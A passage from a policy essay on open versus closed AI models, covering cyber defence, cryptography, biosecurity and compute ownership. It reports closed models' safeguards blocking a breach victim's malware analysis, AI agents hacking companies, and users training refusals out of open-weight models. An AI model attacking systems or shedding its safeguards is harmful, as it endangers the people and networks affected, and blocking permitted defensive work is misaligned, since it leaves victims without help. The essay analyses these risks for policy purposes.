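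Hugging Face used AI to detect the break-in and then investigate it. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it tried frontier models first, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. In this account, the open model was used to investigate the attack, which is not quite the same as the patching that Zuckerberg mentions. Hugging Face saw no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models or software that people download from it.

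The incident still supports his side of the argument. The attacking models came from a leading lab's tests, so restricting access to them had not contained them. The safeguards on closed models hindered the victim, who needed help within hours. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre said AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, so the problem isn't limited to one careless lab.

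But a model that helps any victim without asking questions will also help an attacker. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites the security vendor ThreatDown, which counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as free of guardrails. People downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells security products, and a download is not an attack, but the number suggests that the original models' refusals now do little to stop anyone who looks for an alternative.

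Developers of closed models could instead lift the safeguards for people they have vetted. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described three levels of access for security professionals. The lowest covers responding to incidents and analyzing malware, so it is meant for companies in Hugging Face's position. The Hacker News reported that in a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the lowest level and none at the middle level, which is for authorized simulated attacks on systems.

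This kind of vetting gives defenders more access than the public gets. But a company has to apply before it needs the help, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. A small firm in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would be better off with the open model.

### Finding, fixing and installing

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it and the owner of each machine installs the fix. AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them or installing the fixes. Thousands of copies of a model can read code at once, day and night. Fixing takes longer when people disagree about what the program should do, as they did at PHP. AI can write the patch, but AI-written patches sometimes introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to check them. Installing depends on the owner, who may not want to restart a hospital's computers or may have forgotten the machine exists.

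An attacker doesn't need to agree with anyone, and can study a released fix to learn where the flaw was. Suppose attackers have a working attack *a* days after the release. Owners who look after their machines take *m* days on average to install the fix, at a steady rate, and a share *u* of machines never get it. The share still exposed when the attack is ready is:

*u* + (1 − *u*)*e*^(−*a*/*m*)

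The table takes *u* as 15 per cent, like the old versions of PHP. The times are illustrations.

| Time until attackers are ready | Average time to install on maintained machines | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 46% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 97% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 46% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 15% |

If AI makes attackers 30 times faster but installation takes as long as before, the exposed share of machines doubles, even though both sides have the same AI. If both become 30 times faster, the share stays the same. Defenders gain only if AI speeds up their slowest step by more than it speeds up the attack, and even then they cannot get the share below 15 per cent. If half of all machines never get the fix, as Cisco's researchers feared for PHP, the minimum is 50 per cent.

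Personal agents could affect *m*. A shopkeeper who never thinks about updates might have an agent that installs them overnight, which is a fair reading of Zuckerberg's claim that widely held AI would update every system. But the agent needs permission to install updates, and a server that everyone has forgotten has no agent to update it.

Zuckerberg's longer-term answer is code that engineers can prove secure. Proofs could also speed up fixes. If a fix came with a proof that it removed the flaw and didn't change the program's other behaviour, a maintainer could accept it without days of checking, and human checking is the step that has delayed Glasswing. But PHP's developers couldn't avoid changing other behaviour, and every option left somebody worse off. A proof can't settle who that should be. Provably secure software also has to be installed on the machines that run the old version, and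 a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

### What the yearly totals can show

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

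A steady share of 1.4 per cent means 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total, so attackers probably used about twice as many different flaws as the year before. The damage may not have doubled, because one flaw can affect a handful of machines or several million, and the figures don't include victims or losses.

The rise in recorded flaws is just as ambiguous. Most of them were already in the software, so a high number could mean that defenders are working through a backlog of old flaws that will eventually run out. It could also mean that defenders are disclosing flaws faster than owners can install the fixes, which gives attackers a list of targets. The totals also don't separate flaws found with restricted models from those found with public ones, so they can't show which kind of access works better.

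VulnCheck has traced 442 of the year's published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, they would have exploited about six, and the chance of two or fewer is about 5 per cent. Garrity thinks the low number shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Private reporting could equally explain it, if owners had the fix before attackers knew about the flaw. Some of the flaws are also very recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

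### When the weakness is mathematical

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and believe the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

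A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm can't be patched, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. A connection is safe only when the computers at both ends have switched, and switching doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. In the formula above, *m* could be years, so publishing a fast method of attack would leave nearly everything exposed.

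Secrecy also hinders defenders less here than it would have hindered PHP's developers, who had to understand the flaw to repair it. A bank can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. This is therefore the hardest case for wide access, because giving everyone the method would greatly help attackers but hardly help most defenders.

However, the secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, much as several teams found the same flaws in PHP, and another discoverer might tell nobody. Open-weight models could soon find the same weaknesses, although the unreleased models behind these discoveries may be well ahead of any public ones.

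Secrecy also leaves everyone else dependent on the people who know the secret methods. Days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published papers on a different subject, the lattice cryptography behind the new standards, including one with a new attack. Because the work was public, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, could check it. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the American standards. Independent cryptographers can't check methods they haven't seen. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so someone in Brazil who uses the same algorithms has to hope that the US government will repair the weakness rather than exploit it.

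The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In a joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The safeguards could also hamper honest cryptographers, who test systems by trying to break them.

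*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, argues against slowing the research. She wants careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her position allows a company to withhold a method while people switch to replacement systems, but a halt to research would also stop the work of finding out whether those replacements are sound. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers supported the security of some such replacements.

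Buterin has a lot at stake in this, because d/acc's private identity checks, its blockchains and the signatures for his soft pause all rely on cryptography. Switching to new cryptography may also be harder for decentralized systems. A browser maker can send it to users in an automatic update. Ethereum's developers can write a new version, but the people who run the network have to agree to adopt it, and owners may have to move their money to new keys. Nobody can do that for an owner who has died or lost the old key, unless those who run the network agree to override the rules that protect everyone's property.

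## Biological misuse, where one failure may be enough

Biology is the hardest case for a balance of power because other people's AI capabilities can't undo an infection. They can only help prevent an attack or limit how far the disease spreads. An engineered disease may also spread before anyone knows there has been an attack. Bostrom argues that a few attackers can't be deterred by anything, including the threat of retaliation.

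### How small chances add up

Suppose *N* people have a dangerous capability, and each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. Each person causes none with a chance of 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that nobody causes one is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a billion people with a chance of one in a billion each, this is about 63 per cent a year.

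| Yearly chance for each of a billion people | At least one catastrophe in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1% |

Each person's yearly chance, *p*, would have to be about one in a trillion to keep the risk over a century below 10 per cent. Nobody has measured *p*, and the formula assumes that people act independently, are equally dangerous, and are all able to carry out an attack.

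People's chances of causing a catastrophe probably aren't independent, since they would use similar models and face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI makes such attacks practical, giving everyone a *p* of one in 100 million, and a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't, leaving *p* at zero. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of a catastrophe this year is 10 per cent instead of 63. A year without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the attacks aren't practical, though only until a better model came out. But one successful attack could teach others how to do it, so catastrophes might come in clusters.

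The total risk can be just as high when people's chances are unequal. If a thousand people each have a yearly chance of one in a thousand and everybody else has none, the total is again 63 per cent. The remedy would be different, though, because giving AI to the other billion people would be harmless, and vetting would solve the problem if anyone could pick out the thousand.

The assumption about ability matters most. If one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, and each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year, *p* is one in a billion. If none of them can succeed, *p* is zero however many there are. AI could raise their chance of success, and researchers have tried to measure by how much.

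### What novices could do in a laboratory

The best public evidence is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

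Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

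AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where participants could follow step-by-step instructions. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is only moderately reassuring about mid-2025 models. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had just four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the work was also easier than a real attack would be, because the laboratory was already stocked, nobody had to combine the steps into one project, and some tasks were simplified.

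Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, often close to or above the level of human experts. The obstacle in the laboratory trial may therefore have been a lack of practical skill more than a lack of knowledge. The need for practical skill protects people against a novice working alone, but less against a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise. Neither study tested biologists of that kind.

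The models have also improved a great deal since then. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in January 2026, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology. By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

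### Safeguards in weights that anyone can change

Once people have downloaded a model, they can train away its refusals, and the developer can't stop them. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so they are probably far more capable than any model in the trial. If they trail by the same amount in biology, any capability that worries Anthropic in a closed model could soon appear in an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

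Meta said Muse Spark Open met its safety thresholds, but testing a model as released mostly measures how well it refuses. For open weights, the useful test measures what the model can do after a determined user has tried to remove its safeguards.

Developers can make safeguards more durable by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological threats before training their models. These models resisted more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added at the end of training, and performed about as well on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

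Filtering therefore makes misuse slower and more expensive, which helps a lot when most would-be attackers are amateurs. It helps less against a group with its own experts and documents. It could also make the model less useful to people working on vaccines, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge. All developers of strong open models would have to filter, since an attacker can choose a model trained without it.

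### Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harm appears

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg approaches biological and chemical risk with "additional humility" because there are few precedents to show how likely it is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, but this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wants AI labs to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and speed up cures. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

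His view has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. However, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one had been 5 per cent a year, there would still be a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. The record also predates expert AI assistants. And the lack of profit explains only why criminals who want money stay away, whereas Aum was not trying to make money when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

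Changing course after harm appears is a sensible policy for a model on Meta's servers, which Meta can restrict the same day, but it suits open weights badly. If a developer publishes a stronger model every three months and the first harmful case takes a year to come to light, the developer will have published four more models by then and can't withdraw any of them. The first clear evidence of harm might also be a catastrophe.

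The policy would work better if smaller warnings came first, such as a failed attempt or a suspicious order for materials, and if somebody had the job of collecting them. Developers could also keep each model on their own servers for a while before publishing the weights. Meta did something like this with Muse Spark, which it kept closed for its first six months. But watching people use a model with its safeguards on doesn't show what they will do once they can remove those safeguards. The private mode Zuckerberg promises would also hide some of the evidence.

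His emphasis on cures is stronger. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100 million in the 60 days it might take to produce and distribute a vaccine. If AI halves that time, the number is about 100,000. Zuckerberg wants the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to streamline how they test and approve treatments, which would also help with natural diseases. However, a cure that takes a month does nothing for the people infected in the first month, so something has to slow the disease until the cure arrives.

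### Buterin's pandemic of 2042

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines how his defences might deal with a new disease in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media has already stopped two potential pandemics early. This time prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 per cent. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Open-source instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make will be available within weeks. Most people do nothing, because air filters and ventilation already protect them.

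Two months later the disease is gone. It could have been five times worse than Covid, but 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive. This and the clean air were enough to push the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below one.

The scenario is possible, but it leaves little room for error. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and clean air prevents 60 per cent of infections, reducing that number to two. Suppose also that people who follow the protocol are half as likely to catch the disease, and infect a quarter as many others if they do.

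| Infections that clean air prevents | People who follow the protocol | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.4 |
| 60% | None | 2.0 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.6 |

Neither measure is enough by itself. Even if everyone who followed the protocol were perfectly protected, the disease would keep spreading among the 40 per cent who ignore it unless clean air had already brought the reproduction number below 2.5. So the filters have to be in place before the outbreak, since nobody can install them in every building in a week.

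With a reproduction number of 0.95, the disease would also fade slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, new cases would still be at more than half their starting level after two months. At 0.6, they would fall by more than 99 per cent in that time. Buterin's happy ending therefore needs compliance above the minimum, or a vaccine that brings cases down faster. For a disease as contagious as measles, with a reproduction number of 18, the same clean air and 60 per cent would only lower that number to 3.4.

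Buterin prefers this kind of defence because it doesn't require anyone to find the attacker. In *My response to AI 2027* he calls it "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". *The Four Pillars*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an attacker has too many options to prepare against each one. It recommends protective equipment, buildings that block or sterilize pathogens, warning systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and rapid medical treatments.

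The world is a long way from the 2042 scenario. The Belfer Center finds that health systems still often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. Buterin thinks many of the missing measures need no coercion and at most about $5 billion of government money. That may be enough to develop the technology, but installing it would cost more. At $200 a room, air cleaners for 100 million rooms would cost $20 billion, not counting electricity and new filters. This could still be worth the money, since Covid cost the world trillions.

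It is a bargain for society, though not always for the person who pays. A restaurant owner who installs filters protects customers, their families and strangers, but gets little of that value back. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* suggests putting ventilation, filtration and perhaps far-ultraviolet lamps into building codes, as governments did with sprinklers and fire alarms. Startups that develop treatments and detection systems have a similar problem, since their main customer is usually a government. Even the most decentralized part of Buterin's plan may therefore need a public authority to require or pay for it.

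### Who makes DNA suppliers check their orders

Zuckerberg thinks physical components will be easier to control than knowledge, and synthetic DNA is the clearest example. Laboratories order it online from specialist companies or print it on a benchtop machine. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists exposed the danger in 2002 by synthesizing poliovirus, and that private groups developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s.

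A weakness of voluntary screening is that only careful suppliers pay for it. An attacker also needs only one supplier to make a mistake. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the laboratory trial. The organization wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

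Suppose four in five suppliers screen orders, and those that do catch nine dangerous orders in ten. A randomly chosen supplier would let a dangerous order through 28 per cent of the time. Someone who tried five suppliers without being reported would succeed at least once 81 per cent of the time. If the first refusal led the police to stop the buyer, the chance would stay close to 28 per cent. Much of the benefit of screening therefore comes from reporting refused orders, which works only if someone receives the reports and can act on them.

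The United States has moved in this direction. In May 2025, a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace the earlier rules, which are described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, send orders above a minimum length to a verified screener, and report the orders it flags. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.

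A researcher who violates the national policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it replaces suppliers' promises with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the health department keeps the public list of approved suppliers.

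The policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王 quotes three scientists who raise other concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that an order could be split among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that DNA synthesis isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

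Split orders illustrate why screening needs a central rule-maker. Even honest suppliers can miss them when working separately, whereas one body comparing the suppliers' records would see them. That body needn't do everything itself. Under the American policy, a public agency writes the standards, verified screeners check the orders, and the FBI and other authorities receive the reports. The encrypted screening that Nielsen favours would limit how much the screeners learn about honest customers' research, but somebody would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous and make every supplier check for them.

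The rules would also affect Buterin's 2042 clinics. A vaccine often contains part of the virus's genetic code, so a screener might flag the order a clinic most urgently needs. Clinics could make vaccines without a big pharmaceutical company, but they would still need the screener's permission. The authorities would need a fast way to approve emergency orders.

Many people who disagree about open models agree that orders for synthetic DNA should be screened. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter asking Congress to require screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier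 selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. A law would be harder to undo than the present policy, which a future president could revise.

Other governments are working on their own rules. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology proposal, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reports that Britain plans tighter controls on the use of AI in making genes. A treaty may not be necessary at first. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. A laboratory in India that bought from such a supplier would be part of a safer system, but India would have no say in which sequences count as dangerous.

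## Whether open models spread power when computing stays concentrated

Open-weight models have spread widely enough since 2025 to test whether publishing weights redistributes power, a separate question from whether it makes people safer. By late 2026 anyone could download models, most of them from Chinese companies, that were only months behind the best closed ones. But a few American companies had increased their share of the world's AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

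### Who makes open models and who uses them

DeepSeek became famous at the start of 2025, partly because its models were cheap to run. They use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, credits DeepSeek with improving the design and greatly reducing the computing it needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4 per cent, for each token.

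Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an "Intelligence Index". These are some of the highest scores in its comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, in late 2026.

| Model | Maker | Country | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion | 33 |
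| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |

Many companies can make a good open model, but only Moonshot has made one as good as K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, people could keep using K3.1 Pro, but any better open model would have to come from developers whose models now score at least 11 points lower.

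Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). People's Daily cites a government count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. Neither figure measures the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times.

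Figures on actual use come mostly from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens on it in one week of November, while People's Daily puts AI use inside China at over 500 trillion tokens a day. That is about 3 per cent of a week's use in China. OpenRouter's customers also shop around between models, so open models probably do better there than elsewhere.

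In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Some people use open models to build things no large company would have built for them. A team in Singapore adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. Nobody can switch that model off remotely, which gives the farmers some independence, although the model is far less capable than frontier models.

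### A gap of several months

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap by calculating, for each day, how long ago the best closed model was last no better than that day's best open model. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates. On that generous test, open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. The gap is six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

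| Estimate | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber ability, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
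| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The British estimate comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch's cyber estimate comes from its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong. The gap is larger on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune a model to because they haven't seen the questions. This suggests that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Epoch gives the same reason for thinking its own figure may be too low. It adds that closed labs don't always release their best models, so public tests can't include them.

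Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap with closed models in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Kimi's score of 46 is from a later version with different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and three other leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53. In April, the best open models were six points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Raschka's estimate of about three months takes into account.

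The gap between open and closed models has stayed within a few months since 2023 but has not closed. A model six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Cheap models and scarce machines

Competition has helped make AI much cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Better chips and smaller models explain part of the drop. Public weights also keep prices down, because any company with suitable hardware can sell the same model, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of running it.

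Open models also limit what developers of closed models can charge. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average task on its index cost $0.94 with Moonshot's open Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If a firm thinks a closed model's better work is worth an extra 50 cents a task, the developer can charge it up to $1.44. Above that, the firm would do better with Kimi, and the option to switch limits the price even if the firm never uses it.

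The price of using open models can also rise. Moonshot raised its price per million output tokens from $4 to $15 with Kimi K3, then charged $10 for K3.1 Pro. In August DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When hardware is scarce, free weights don't keep prices low, and much of the extra money goes to the hardware's owners.

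In Mozilla's survey of developers, the cost of infrastructure or computing was the most common problem with open models, at 27 per cent. Open models also reached production, meaning real use by customers, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames this gap more on a lack of tools for deploying open models than on any lack of ability. Closed developers sell a finished service with security certificates and someone to call when it breaks, which a hospital doesn't get by downloading open weights.

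### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, and three-quarters of that share runs on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The estimates don't cover every owner and leave out chips smuggled into China.

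Open models improved greatly in those two years, but the ownership of chips became more concentrated. This is strong evidence that publishing weights doesn't by itself spread compute. It doesn't show that open models caused the concentration, since demand for AI of every kind was rising.

The labs that use the most compute often don't own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these labs were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

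| Developer | Estimated capacity used | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies much of the computing power that Anthropic, its competitor, needs. A start-up that runs an open model in the cloud also depends on its cloud provider, and it has far less bargaining power than Anthropic.

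Epoch AI finds that the leading labs don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, although their share may become much larger within a few years. China is also building a second source of chips. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily. This makes China less dependent on American hardware, but it does little to help countries or people who have neither kind of chip.

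David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West predicted much of this in a 2024 Nature article, *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and extend some open models. But large-scale AI requires data, labour, software tools and computing power, and a few large companies control much of each. Those companies can gain from openness because outsiders improve their tools for free and rent their servers.

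The article is right about compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot are partial counterexamples to its argument about competition. Both became important without being among the giants it discussed, and both used openness to win customers. The article's point about data has also held up. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish its model's weights, data and training code, but it needed public supercomputers to train the model.

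### Ten copies and ten million

Suppose two groups have the same open model. One runs ten copies and the other runs ten million, with each copy working on its own task.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them. If a set of 35 can work on 200 tasks at once, the first group needs one set and will hardly use it. The second needs 50,000 sets, or 1.75 million chips, which is about as much computing power as OpenAI was using for everything at the end of 2025.

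How much the second group gains depends on whether it can divide the work.

| Task | Ten copies | Ten million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Check ten million programs, at one day each | 2,700 years | 1 day |
| A project of 1,000 days, 1 per cent of which can't be divided | 109 days | 10 days |
| A project of 1,000 days, 10 per cent of which can't be divided | 190 days | 100 days |

In the last case, a million times as many copies finish the task less than twice as fast. Someone who wants advice on a contract or a second opinion on a diagnosis loses little by having only ten copies. For such people, open weights do much of what Zuckerberg hopes personal superintelligence will do.

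The first row is closer to how large organizations use power. Ten million copies could read ten million people's messages, argue with ten million voters individually or look for flaws in every system a country runs. They could also attempt things that are very unlikely to work. If each attempt has a one-in-ten-million chance of success, ten copies making one attempt each have a one-in-a-million chance of at least one success, while ten million copies have a 63 per cent chance.

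A million people with ten copies each would match the larger group in total only if they had the hardware and agreed on what to do with it. Most people's hardware won't run the best models. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one server 10 points below.

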